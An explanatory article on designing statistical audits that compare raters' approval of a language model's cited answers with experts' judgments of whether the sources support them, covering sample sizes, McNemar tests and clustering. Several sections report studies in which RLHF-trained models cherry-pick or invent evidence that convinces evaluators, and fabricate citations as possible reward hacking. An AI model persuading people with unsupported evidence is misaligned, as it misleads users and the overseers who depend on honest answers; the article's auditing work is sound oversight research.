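# Statistical design of expert support audits during reinforcement-learning training

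## What does an expert support audit measure?

In an expert support audit, specialists sample a language model's answers during training, read the sources each answer cites, and decide whether the cited evidence establishes the answer. Ordinary raters, like those whose judgments drive the training, say whether they approve of the same answers. The auditors then compare the two sets of verdicts. They repeat this at several points in training because a model trained on people's approval may improve faster at citing evidence that wins approval than at citing evidence that establishes its answers.

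### Training on approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a language model that can already answer questions. People rate its answers, or say which of two answers they prefer. Asking a person about every answer produced in training would cost far too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the human judgments by giving each answer a number, the reward score. An optimisation algorithm then repeatedly samples answers from the language model, scores them, and adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, used this procedure to train GopherCite, a DeepMind system that backs each answer with a verbatim quote from a web page. They trained its reward model on 33,242 rated pairs of answers.

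Developers save copies of the model as training goes on. Each saved copy is a checkpoint, and an audit runs on checkpoints. The number of training steps between two checkpoints is a poor guide to how much the model has changed, so researchers often use the KL distance (Kullback-Leibler divergence) from the starting model instead:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\left[\log \pi_t(y\mid x)-\log \pi_0(y\mid x)\right]$$

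Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi_t$ is the checkpoint, $x$ is a question and $y$ is an answer the checkpoint produces. The distance is zero when both models give every answer the same probability. With natural logarithms, a distance of 2 means the checkpoint's answers are typically about seven times as likely under the checkpoint as under the starting model. Many training set-ups also penalise this distance, as Menick and colleagues did to keep their model from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

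Whether any of this pushes the model towards good evidence depends on what the raters and the reward model are shown. GopherCite's reward model received the question, the answer and the chosen quote, but not the document the quote came from, because Menick and colleagues wanted it to judge from the same information as the human raters. A quote that misrepresents its document therefore loses no reward unless it also looks wrong on its face. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) had already described the problem in a version of GPT-3 that searches the web. The training procedure gave that model an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters would find convincing, even if those references did not reflect a fair assessment of the evidence.

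*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the mechanism formally for a related bias, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Whether training increases or decreases the behaviour depends on its covariance with the learned reward among the starting model's answers. To a first approximation, the behaviour spreads if answers that show it score higher, on average, than answers that don't. This reasoning doesn't seem specific to sycophancy, so it also gives a prediction for citations once there are numbers to apply it to.

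### Plausible answers and supported answers

The audit's distinction between plausible and supported answers goes back at least to GopherCite's instructions for raters, who judged the two separately. An answer was *plausible* if it would be a reasonable reply in a conversation, which ruled out off-topic or incoherent answers. It was *supported* if the evidence was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". Raters had to mark an answer as unsupported if they needed any extra information to be convinced, or if they happened to know that it was false.

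An answer can be judged plausible or supported without being both. When asked on what day the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3", GopherCite answered Saturday 17 March 1977 and quoted lyrics that contain no date, so the answer was plausible but unsupported. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, it replied that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted a page that said so. Raters marked this reply as supported but not plausible, presumably because it doesn't explain why.

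An expert support audit keeps this distinction but has different people give the two verdicts. In GopherCite, the same paid raters gave both. They saw only the quote and judged support by whether it convinced them, so a convincing quote passed even if it was insufficient evidence. In the audit, *support* means that an expert with the sources and enough time has judged that the cited evidence establishes the answer. *Approval* means a yes, for whatever mix of reasons, from the kind of rater whose judgments train the reward. Menick and colleagues note that a cited study may look convincing to a reader who doesn't know that several other studies failed to replicate it. A specialist is more likely to know about those failures, though specialists can be persuaded by insufficient evidence too.

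Support is also different from truth. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of one GopherCite model's answers both plausible and supported, while only 22.2% were truthful and informative. One such answer was that drinking Red Bull gives you wings, with the company's slogan as evidence. An expert would reject that answer, but support and truth can differ even when experts do the rating. If an answer is true but its citation doesn't establish it, an audit should count it as unsupported.

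### Three quantities from one table

In an example with hypothetical figures, raters approve 80% of a medical model's answers, and experts find 70% of the same answers supported. Both groups judge every answer, so each answer falls into one of four cells, depending on whether raters approved it and whether experts found it supported.

| | Experts: supported | Experts: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
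| **Raters approve** | 65% | 15% | 80% |
| **Raters do not approve** | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| **Total** | 70% | 30% | 100% |

An answer in the 15% cell at the top might recommend a drug for elderly patients but cite a trial in young adults. An answer in the 5% cell might be correct and properly sourced, but cite a dense guideline table that raters found hard to follow.

The *approval-support gap* is the share of answers approved minus the share supported, here 80 − 70 = 10 percentage points. The 65% of answers that pass on both sides appear in both totals and drop out of the subtraction, so the gap depends only on the two kinds of disagreement:

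$$\text{gap} = (65+15)-(65+5) = 15-5 = 10 \text{ points}$$

The *unsupported-approval rate* is the share of approved answers that experts find unsupported, meaning that the evidence doesn't establish the answer. In this example, the rate is 15/80 = 18.75%.

The gap between approval and support can understate how often raters go wrong, because approvals of unsupported answers and rejections of supported ones offset each other. Suppose that, for the invented model, answers that raters rejected but experts found supported made up 15% of all answers instead of 5%, and only 5% failed on both sides. Approval would still be 80%, but support would also be 80%, so the gap would be zero. A developer who looked only at the gap would conclude that approval tracks support perfectly, even though the unsupported-approval rate would still be 18.75% and users who relied on approved answers would be no better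 off.

Experts and raters therefore need to judge the same answers. If raters judged one random sample and experts another, the audit would estimate the totals of 80% and 70%, and hence the gap, but not the cells. With those totals, anywhere from 10% to 30% of answers could be approved and unsupported, so the unsupported-approval rate could be anywhere from 12.5% to 37.5%.

The audit's third quantity is the change in the gap or in the rate between two checkpoints, and the condition from Shapira and colleagues is useful here. In the invented example, raters approve 65 of every 70 supported answers (93%) and 15 of every 30 unsupported ones (50%). If reward scores follow approval, supported answers score higher on average, so training on approval should at first make support more common. In the extreme case, training eliminates every answer that raters would not approve and leaves the approved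 ones in their old proportions. Approval then rises to 100%, support rises from 70% to 81.25%, and the gap widens from 10 points to 18.75, while the unsupported-approval rate stays the same.

So the gap can widen even as the model's evidence improves. A widening gap means that approval has increased relative to support, which is important if approval is used to measure progress, but it does not by itself mean that the model has learned to cite convincing but insufficient evidence. A rise in the unsupported-approval rate is stronger evidence of this, because it means that the answers people accept have become worse supported. This could happen if the reward model scores persuasive unsupported answers above plain supported ones, or if the model discovers ways of persuading during training that it rarely used at the start. An audit that reports changes in the gap and the unsupported-approval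 rate, along with the overall share of supported answers, can show whether support is improving overall and whether accepted answers are becoming worse supported.

### What happens to approval in real training runs

The best-known experiment on approval diverging from quality is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). They trained models of about seven billion parameters on two tasks, answering questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and writing short programs. For each task they drew 250 questions and had people judge answers from before and after RLHF, without telling them which model had written each answer. Evaluators had three minutes for an answer about a passage and ten minutes for a program, which they could run and test. An answer counted as approved if the evaluator was more than 50% confident it was correct. For the passage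 questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one built from ratings of that task and one from general chat preferences. For programming, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, a stand-in for how their evaluators checked code.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | False positives before RLHF | False positives after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, task ratings | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
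| Passage questions, chat preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. A false positive here is a wrong answer that an evaluator approved. Wen and colleagues counted these only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. When they read the answers, they found that the model invented evidence both before and after training, but that evaluators found the evidence it invented after training more convincing. False positives rose much less when they trained on correctness itself, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the increase.

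These numbers are not audit results, for three reasons. First, the study measured correctness rather than support, so an answer with the right choice and a fabricated quotation counts as correct. Second, its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that people approved, whereas the unsupported-approval rate is the share of approved answers that are unsupported. In the invented example, the nearest equivalent of Wen and colleagues' figure is 15/30 = 50%, while the unsupported-approval rate from the same table is 18.75%. Third, the study compared only the start and the end of training.

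A more serious objection is that the training set-up was broken. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the code that the reward models for the passage task never received the passage. The model in training received a copy cut so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. Under those conditions, a model can learn little besides sounding persuasive. When they restored the passages, used a newer base model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% in the only setting they tested, the one with chat preferences. They did not repeat the human study. It's also a little unclear how much each change contributed, since the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy had already disappeared when they used the newer model with the truncated passages.

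Wen and colleagues' reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique. They argue that they withheld the passage deliberately to imitate real raters, who don't have time to check a long source. This justifies withholding the passage from the reward model better than it justifies giving the model in training a truncated copy, which they defend by saying that truncation is common in popular training software. The effects in the table are probably much larger than a well-built pipeline would produce. But the two sides don't really disagree that persuasion increases reward when whoever or whatever assigns the reward cannot check the source. A medical model whose raters see a quotation and never open the paper partly meets that condition, and an audit measures how far a particular pipeline meets it.

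Other work suggests that the phenomenon isn't limited to one codebase. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. Meanwhile, on a benchmark of marketplace conversations, unverified claims, empty rhetoric, weasel words and technically true but misleading statements became more frequent.

An audit that compares only the first and last checkpoints of a training run could find little change and miss a better model in between. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows runs in which an automated verifier scores each answer against a written rubric. With weak verifiers, the training reward was highest at the final checkpoint, but a separate consensus reward peaked around the middle of training and then fell.

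### Which raters?

The gap depends on the raters as much as on the model, and two large collections of human votes show how much raters can differ. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gathered about 12,000 votes from members of the public who compared pairs of answers from search-equipped models. It fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a regression that predicts which of two answers wins. A positive coefficient means that answers with more of a feature tend to win. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported their claims and 0.27 for irrelevant citations, while contradicting citations had no significant effect. Users seem to have liked irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. The result rests on around 800 conversations in which a language model classified the citations. It is also a correlation, so answers with many irrelevant citations may have pleased people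 for other reasons.

In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison using more than 20,000 votes by researchers on answers to scientific questions, and got different results. Supporting citations had a coefficient of +0.155, and irrelevant or contradicting ones −0.154. The number of citations hardly mattered (0.039, against 0.209 in Search Arena). The voters' expertise is likely part of the reason for the difference, but SciArena also removed formatting, drew only on scholarly papers, and combined irrelevant and contradicting citations into one category, while Miroyan and colleagues kept them separate.

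Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, controlling for the length and content of the answers. Citing a wider spread of sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 points per standard deviation, while citing more often lowered it by 3.5 points. The effects differed when language models judged the answers. With Skywork, a reward model, citing more often lowered the chance of winning by 12.8 points per standard deviation. None of these model judges had access to the sources.

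An audit therefore has to get its approval verdicts from the same kind of raters as those whose judgments trained the reward, working under the same conditions. If the developers of the invented medical model had trained it on votes from the public, asking physicians for the approval verdicts would probably understate the gap that the training exploits.

### Samples and chance

Experts can check only a sample of answers, so every estimate of the quantities above has *sampling error*, the difference between the sample's figure and the figure for all the answers the checkpoint would give. A sample of 100 answers from the invented model would contain, on average, 15 that are approved but unsupported and 5 that are supported but not approved, a gap of 10 points. By chance, a sample could easily contain 11 and 8 instead, a gap of 3 points. A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as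 a range, computed by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. For example, Menick and colleagues report that raters found 80.0% of their best model's answers to one set of 115 questions plausible and supported, with a 90% interval of plus or minus 6.1 points. When an audit tests whether a gap exists or has grown, its *false-alarm rate* is the probability of reporting a gap or a change when there is none, and its *power* is the probability of detecting one of a stated size when it is there. For a given sample size, lowering the false-alarm rate also lowers the power, so improving both requires more labels, and the number needed can be calculated.

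A recent study of fabricated citations shows why statistical power deserves attention before the results come in. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to twelve checkpoints of openly available models and found that the fabrication rate rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. He had also preregistered a prediction that the rise would be steepest on the questions where fabrication is most tempting, which would have been better evidence that the reward was responsible. That pattern didn't appear, but the design had only 73% power for the effect he had registered, so it would have missed a real effect of that size about one time in four. Adding three checkpoints raised the power to 83%, and the pattern was still absent. This makes the null result more credible, though a smaller effect could still have gone undetected. Naboulsi's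 answer to the title's question is "possibly, but not proven", since simple obedience to a request for sources could produce the same overall rise.

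## How many answers must experts check to detect a gap of a given size?

An audit of the invented medical model, where approval exceeds support by 10 points, needs about 150 answers to show that the gap exists. Showing that the gap has grown to 15 points by a later checkpoint takes about 600 to 1,200 answers from each of the two checkpoints. Both figures come from the same formula and depend most on the size of the gap and how often raters and experts disagree.

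### From one answer to a sample size

Each answer gets an approval score of 1 if the rater approves it and 0 if not, and a support score of 1 if the expert finds it supported and 0 if not. Let $D$ be the approval score minus the support score. Then $D$ is +1 for an approved but unsupported answer, −1 for a supported answer that the rater rejected, and 0 when the rater and expert agree. The average of $D$ over a sample is that sample's gap.

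Write $p_{10}$ for the share of answers where $D$ is +1 and $p_{01}$ for the share where it is −1. The square of $D$ is 1 for every disagreement and 0 for every agreement, so its average is $p_{10}+p_{01}$, and the variance follows:

$$\mathrm{Var}(D)=\mathbb{E}[D^2]-\mathbb{E}[D]^2=p_{10}+p_{01}-(p_{10}-p_{01})^2$$

In the invented model this comes to 0.15 + 0.05 − 0.10² = 0.19.

With $n$ answers, the sample's gap has a standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) of $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(D)/n}$. An audit at the usual 5% significance level reports a gap when the sample's gap lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because chance takes a model with no gap that far in only 5% of samples. A true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass that threshold only half the time, since the sample's gap is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. For 80% power the true gap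 has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Setting the gap equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(D)}{\text{gap}^2}\approx\frac{7.85\times\mathrm{Var}(D)}{\text{gap}^2}$$

For the invented model, 7.85 × 0.19 / 0.10² is 149, or about 150 answers.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same formula for two language models that answer the same questions. In an audit, raters and experts take the place of the two models. In Miller's example, where the variance is 1/9, it takes 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference. Detecting a 3-point gap in an audit like the invented example would take about 1,740 answers, because yes/no verdicts that conflict on a fifth of answers vary more than the smooth scores in Miller's example.

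Stricter standards require more answers. Raising the power to 90% takes 200 answers, and lowering the false-alarm rate to 1%, as an audit that tests many checkpoints might have to, takes about 220. Detecting a smaller gap requires far more answers than either change, because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

| True gap | Answers needed if raters and experts disagree on 20% of answers | Answers needed if they disagree on 30% |
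|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3,920 | 5,880 |
| 5 points | 620 | 930 |
| 10 points | 150 | 230 |
| 20 points | 32 | 52 |

The table assumes a two-sided test at 5% significance with 80% power. It also assumes that every answer is equally likely to be selected, that verdicts on different answers are independent, and that experts make no mistakes. An audit that checks some kinds of answer more often needs weights. "Disagree" covers both approved answers that are unsupported and rejected answers that are supported, so with 20% disagreement, a 20-point gap is possible only if every disagreement is an approved but unsupported answer.

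Detecting a gap takes far fewer answers than measuring it precisely. With 150 answers, the 95% confidence interval around a 10-point gap runs from about 3 to 17 points. A developer could conclude from this that approval overstates support, but could say very little about whether the overstatement is slight or serious. Narrowing the interval to 3 points on either side of the estimate takes about 810 answers.

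A failure to detect a gap also does not show that the gap is small. An audit of 150 answers has only 28% power to detect a 5-point gap. When an audit this small does detect the gap, its estimate will be too high, at roughly 7 points or more, because a smaller estimate would not be statistically significant.

Auditors must estimate the disagreement rate before the audit starts, usually from a pilot or an earlier checkpoint, and small pilots give imprecise estimates. If raters and experts disagree on 10 of 50 pilot answers, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 11% to 33%, and the number of answers needed to detect a 10-point gap could be anywhere from 80 to 250. The gap used in the formula should be the smallest one that would change what the developer does, and the auditors should choose it before anyone sees a label. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala,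 2026) gives an example of why the observed difference is a poor guide. Two models on a public leaderboard differed by 0.46 points over 10,042 questions. That difference was just significant, but detecting a difference of that size with 80% power would take about twice as many questions.

### Only the disagreements count

The standard test for paired yes/no data is McNemar's, which dates from 1947. Let $b$ be the number of approved but unsupported answers in the sample and $c$ the number of supported answers that raters turned down. If there is no gap, a disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and the test asks whether the split is too lopsided for that:

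$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

The audit reports a gap when $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. This test is nearly the same as the earlier calculation, since $b-c$ is $n$ times the sample's gap and $b+c$ is $n$ times the disagreement rate. The only difference is that McNemar's test computes the variance as if there were no gap, which gives 0.20 for the invented model instead of 0.19 and raises the required sample size from 149 to 157. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about videos, uses this version to calculate the smallest effects it could detect.

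Answers on which the rater and expert agree contribute nothing to the gap or to the test for it, so two audits of the same size can differ a lot in the gaps they can detect. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, a 3.0-point improvement was stronger evidence than a 3.5-point improvement on the same number of questions, because the systems compared in the 3.0-point case disagreed on far fewer answers.

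For the invented model, 150 answers contain about 30 disagreements on average, split three to one. This matches the requirement in *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for unfair treatment. Its tables use exact coin-toss probabilities instead of a formula, and they also give about 30 disagreements as the number needed to detect a three-to-one split with 80% power.

An auditor who doesn't trust the pilot could fix the number of disagreements in advance instead of the number of answers. Experts check randomly chosen answers until they find 30 disagreements, and the auditor then tests once. When they stop depends on how often raters and experts disagree, not on which of them was more generous, so this stopping rule doesn't add false alarms. However, the auditor can't know beforehand how long the checking will take.

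McNemar's test comes in several versions, and the usual advice is to use the exact one in small samples. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake checked this advice in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs (*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, 2013). The exact test's false-alarm rate averaged only 2%, well below the 5% allowed, and this reduced its power. The ordinary test, with the $z$ above, exceeded 5% fairly often but never went beyond 5.37%. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the *mid-p* version, which uses the exact test's probabilities but gives the observed result only half weight. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5%, and it had almost as much power as the ordinary test. In one of their examples, 161 patients had their disease status recorded before and after a treatment, and 22 changed status, 16 one way and 6 the other. The exact test gave a p-value of 0.053 and the mid-p test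 0.035, so only the mid-p result was significant at the 5% level.

The choice of test matters even more in the bottom row of the table, where 32 answers should reveal a 20-point gap if all disagreements go the same way. The ordinary test needs at least four such disagreements to detect a gap, which gives it 91% power with 32 answers. The mid-p test needs five, for 80% power, and the exact test needs six, for 64%.

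The audit needs raters and experts to judge the same answers so that it can fill in its four cells, and this also saves labels. If the two groups judged separate samples, the variance would be 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.37, and each group would have to judge about 290 answers. Kotawala found that three widely used power calculations, including the one in the program G\*Power, give half the correct sample size if the user multiplies the result for two separate samples by one minus the correlation between the paired scores. For the invented model, this shortcut gives 74 answers, and an audit of that size would miss the 10-point gap about half the time.

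### Has the gap grown?

Suppose that at a later checkpoint of the invented model 18% of answers are approved but unsupported and 3% are supported but not approved. The gap is now 15 points, and the variance of $D$ is 0.21 − 0.15² = 0.1875. If each checkpoint answers its own random set of prompts, the sampling errors of the two gaps are independent and their variances add:

$$n=\frac{7.85\times(\mathrm{Var}(D_1)+\mathrm{Var}(D_2))}{\text{change}^2}=\frac{7.85\times(0.19+0.1875)}{0.05^2}\approx 1{,}190$$

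Experts must check nearly 1,200 answers at each of the two checkpoints, or nearly 2,400 in all. The number per checkpoint is about eight times the original 150. It quadruples because the change is half the size of the original gap, and it doubles again because the results at both checkpoints are now uncertain.

Giving both checkpoints the same prompts can lower the number. Some prompts invite persuasive but unsupported answers from any version of the model, perhaps because the evidence on the topic is thin, and comparing the checkpoints prompt by prompt removes this shared difficulty. If $r$ is the correlation between the two checkpoints' values of $D$ on the same prompt, the variance in the numerator falls to

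$$\mathrm{Var}(D_1)+\mathrm{Var}(D_2)-2r\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(D_1)\,\mathrm{Var}(D_2)}$$

About 590 answers per checkpoint are enough when $r$ = 0.5, about 950 when $r$ = 0.2, and about 240 when $r$ = 0.8.

It's hard to say which of these an audit should expect. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference between two models' scores is usually close to the variance of one model's score, which implies a correlation near 0.5. Kotawala found correlations from 0.45 to 0.99 among neighbouring models at the top of one leaderboard. But both results are for correctness scores, whereas $D$ records whether a rater and an expert disagreed about a particular answer, and a later checkpoint may answer the same prompt with a different claim and source. The correlation of $D$ between checkpoints could well be lower, so 0.5 is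 probably an optimistic assumption to use until the first two audited checkpoints provide an estimate.

For the same number of expert labels, an audit can detect a smaller gap by using one answer to each of many questions than by using several answers to each of fewer questions. Miller calculates that with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By Miller's formula, using the same 1,980 labels per model on 1,980 different questions would lower it to about 4.2 points. Averaging several answers per prompt is the standard way to handle answers that vary between attempts, and Wang recommends it because he found that this variation usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. That advice makes sense when a computer does the scoring, but in an audit an expert must check every extra answer.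 Several answers per prompt make sense there only if reading the sources takes most of the expert's time and the answers share those sources.

The formula can also be solved for the *minimum detectable change*, the smallest change that an audit of a given size detects with 80% power. With 150 answers per checkpoint, enough to establish that a 10-point gap exists, the minimum detectable change is about 14 points if the checkpoints use separate prompts and 10 points if they share prompts with a correlation of 0.5. An audit designed to detect a 10-point gap would therefore usually miss an increase in the gap to 15 points.

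Changes in the unsupported-approval rate can be even harder to detect. Suppose that approval in the invented model has risen to 85% by the later checkpoint while support has stayed at 70%, which fits the cells above. The unsupported-approval rate could then have risen from 18.75% to 18/85, or 21.2%. Detecting this 2.4-point rise takes about 4,260 approved answers per checkpoint, and therefore more than 5,000 answers in total from each, if the checkpoints use separate prompts. A 10-point rise would take only about 280 approved answers per checkpoint. A rise in this rate is better evidence than a wider gap that the model has learned to persuade without support, so an audit large enough to detect a wider gap can easily be too small to show why it widened.

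### When few answers fail

The thresholds of 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution, the bell curve that averages of many independent observations approximately follow. The approximation is poor when there are few observations, or few failures among them, because the true distribution is then lopsided. The standard error is also calculated from the same sample as the estimate, so a sample with too few failures makes the estimate too low and the interval too narrow.

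Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of evaluations with known true scores. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve.) With 100 questions, normal intervals with a nominal 95% level contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger in smaller samples. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed data repeatedly, also contained the true score too rarely. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against the bootstrap for samples below 100, and his software reports no statistics below 15.

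For a single share, such as the unsupported-approval rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate that fits the observed share, given the standard error that rate would imply. In an audit of 150 answers from the invented model, about 120 are approved, and the Wilson interval around an unsupported-approval rate of 18.75% runs from about 13% to 27%. If experts checked 40 approved answers and found all of them supported, the normal interval would absurdly run from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval would run from 0% to 8.8%.

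The gap needs a different method because it depends on two cells of the table at once. Bowyer and colleagues describe one for a similar four-cell problem, the counts of a classifier's correct and incorrect verdicts. Applied to an audit, the method first treats every division of answers among the four cells as equally likely. It then updates that assumption with the observed counts and draws a few thousand plausible sets of four shares. Each set gives a gap and an unsupported-approval rate, and the middle 95% of the values for each quantity forms its interval. The starting assumption is equivalent to adding one imaginary answer to every cell, which would matter in an audit of 20 answers but hardly matters in one of 150.

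The sample size at which the normal formula becomes safe is partly a matter of judgment. Miller considers the formula adequate for evaluations with many questions. Kotawala simulated five tests for paired yes/no data with 500 pairs, and all had false-alarm rates within 1.1 points of the intended 5%. Methods for small samples aren't automatically safe in large ones either. Arawjo reports that one Bayesian method for paired data deteriorates beyond about 125 pairs. The normal formula is good enough for planning, because the guess at the disagreement rate is a much bigger source of error. Using the mid-p test and the Wilson interval to analyse the collected labels takes no extra work.

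Developers will want to report audits in which experts check $n$ approved answers and find none unsupported. If the true unsupported-approval rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper confidence bound on $p$ is the rate at which this chance equals 5%, so $(1-p)^n=0.05$. Taking logarithms gives $p\approx 3/n$ for small $p$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This bound is known as the *rule of three*.

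If 150 approved answers contain no failures, the unsupported-approval rate is below about 2%. A bound of 1% requires 300 such answers, and a bound of 0.1% requires 3,000. A single failure raises the bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so one unsupported answer among 300 raises it from 1% to 1.6%. Even a good model can easily fail a test that allows no failures. If the true rate were 0.5%, half of a 1% limit, a sample of 300 would contain no failures only 22% of the time. A developer who expects to pass such a test should plan for a larger sample and allow a few failures in it.

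### Several claims in one answer

Long answers often make several claims, each with its own citation, and experts may judge the claims one by one. Judging five claims in each of 30 answers gives 150 verdicts, but these carry less information than verdicts on 150 separate answers. Claims in one answer share a topic, a search and often a source, so if one is unsupported, the others are more likely to be unsupported too. Using 150 as the sample size in the formula would therefore overstate the audit's ability to detect a gap.

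The *design effect* is the factor by which this similarity inflates the number of verdicts needed. With $m$ claims per answer and a correlation of $\rho$ between the values of $D$ for two claims in the same answer, it is

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho$$

If each answer contains five claims with a correlation of 0.3, the audit needs 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as many verdicts, so 150 verdicts become 330, spread over 66 answers. The 0.3 is an assumption, and an audit should estimate the correlation from its own pilot. If the claims were unrelated, 30 answers would be enough. If the claims in each answer were always all supported or all unsupported, the audit would need 150 answers again, and four of every five verdicts would add no information. Judging claims can still save time when reading the sources takes longer than giving the verdicts. But the audit then measures how many claims are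 supported, not how many answers are fully supported, and a model can have 90% of its claims supported while nearly half of its five-claim answers contain an unsupported one.

Prompts can be related in the same way. If the 150 prompts for the medical model came from 15 clinical guidelines, ten from each, even a correlation of 0.1 would give a design effect of 1.9 and raise the requirement to 285. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error, which corresponds to a design effect of about nine. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by only 10%.

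Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether analysts can predict such effects in advance. The model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws of 100 maths problems from 100 different templates, but 9.2 points across draws of ten variants of each of ten templates. The formula above, with a correlation estimated from a pilot on other questions, underestimated increases of this kind by 13–21%, because the 100-template samples used up much of a small pool of templates, which made their scores unusually stable. An audit that draws prompts from a very large supply avoids this problem.

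When a sample is concentrated on a few sources, correcting its intervals well requires information from outside the sample. In Qiu's ten-template samples, intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only about half the time instead of 95%. Resampling whole templates raised this only to 85%, because ten templates are too few to estimate well how much templates differ. Widening the intervals by the square root of the design effect, with the correlation taken from the pilot, raised it to 93%. The widened intervals were nearly three times as wide as the originals, so it is still better to spread the prompts over many topics from the start.

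Even a tiny correlation in $D$ can greatly increase the number of questions needed if the groups are large. Kotawala compared neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro, a test with about 860 questions in each of 14 subjects. For one pair, the differences between the models had a correlation of only 0.036 within subjects, yet the design effect was over 30 and the number of questions needed rose from 432 to 13,621. One model was better mainly in certain subjects. A medical model's gap could similarly be confined to, say, paediatrics, where trials are scarce. The result of an audit that sampled only a few specialties would then depend mostly on which specialties were sampled.

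### What GopherCite's evaluation could detect

The human evaluation of GopherCite is a useful case because it was careful for its time and close in size to the 150-answer audit. Menick and colleagues started with 307 short factual questions, let raters skip any question, and kept the 115 for which every system in the comparison had a rating. They also sampled 150 questions that ask for an explanation and kept 121. The raters were contractors, so their labels are not expert verdicts in the audit's sense, though their preferences had matched the researchers' own on a test set.

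The margin of 6.1 points around GopherCite's 80.0% on the factual questions comes from the normal approximation at the 90% level, $1.645\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The same formula gives 7.0 points around its best score on the explanatory questions, 66.9%. Most of the other versions have margins of 6 to 8 points. At the more common 95% level, the margins for the two best scores would be 7.3 and 8.4 points. These margins don't account for the skipped questions. If raters tended to skip the answers that were hardest to check, scores on the remaining questions would overstate every system's performance.

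Margins of this size make it difficult to compare versions of the model. When GopherCite generated only one answer to each factual question, reinforcement learning raised the share that raters found plausible and supported from 50.4% to 60.9%. If the two figures came from separate samples, the 95% interval around the 10.5-point improvement would extend 12.8 points either side and include zero. But both versions answered the same 115 questions, which allows a paired analysis. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, the margin would shrink to 9.0 points and the interval would exclude zero. Whether the improvement is significant therefore depends on the correlation, which readers can't work out from the separate intervals.

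An audit that checks 115 answers per checkpoint from the invented medical model could detect a gap of about 11 points. To detect growth in the gap between one checkpoint and another, the audit would need the gap to grow by at least 16 points if the checkpoints used different prompts, or at least 11 points if they used the same prompts and their results had a correlation of 0.5.

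## Should experts check highly approved answers more often?

Experts should check highly approved answers more often if the developer wants to know how many of those answers are unsupported, or how further training is likely to change the model. Extra checks on these answers barely improve the estimate of the overall approval-support gap, and too many make it worse. For any of these estimates, the audit needs to sample randomly from every part of the pool, including the answers that raters rejected, and weight the results to correct for unequal sampling.

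### Strata and weights

An expert's verdict costs far more than a rater's, and the reward model scores every answer for almost nothing. Auditors can therefore know quite a lot about an answer before they decide whether to send it to an expert. They can divide the pool into strata, groups of answers with similar reward scores or the same approval verdict, and sample each stratum at its own rate. If $W_h$ is the share of the pool in stratum $h$, and $\hat s_h$ is the share of the checked answers in that stratum that experts found supported, the estimate of overall support is

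$$\hat S=\sum_h W_h\,\hat s_h$$

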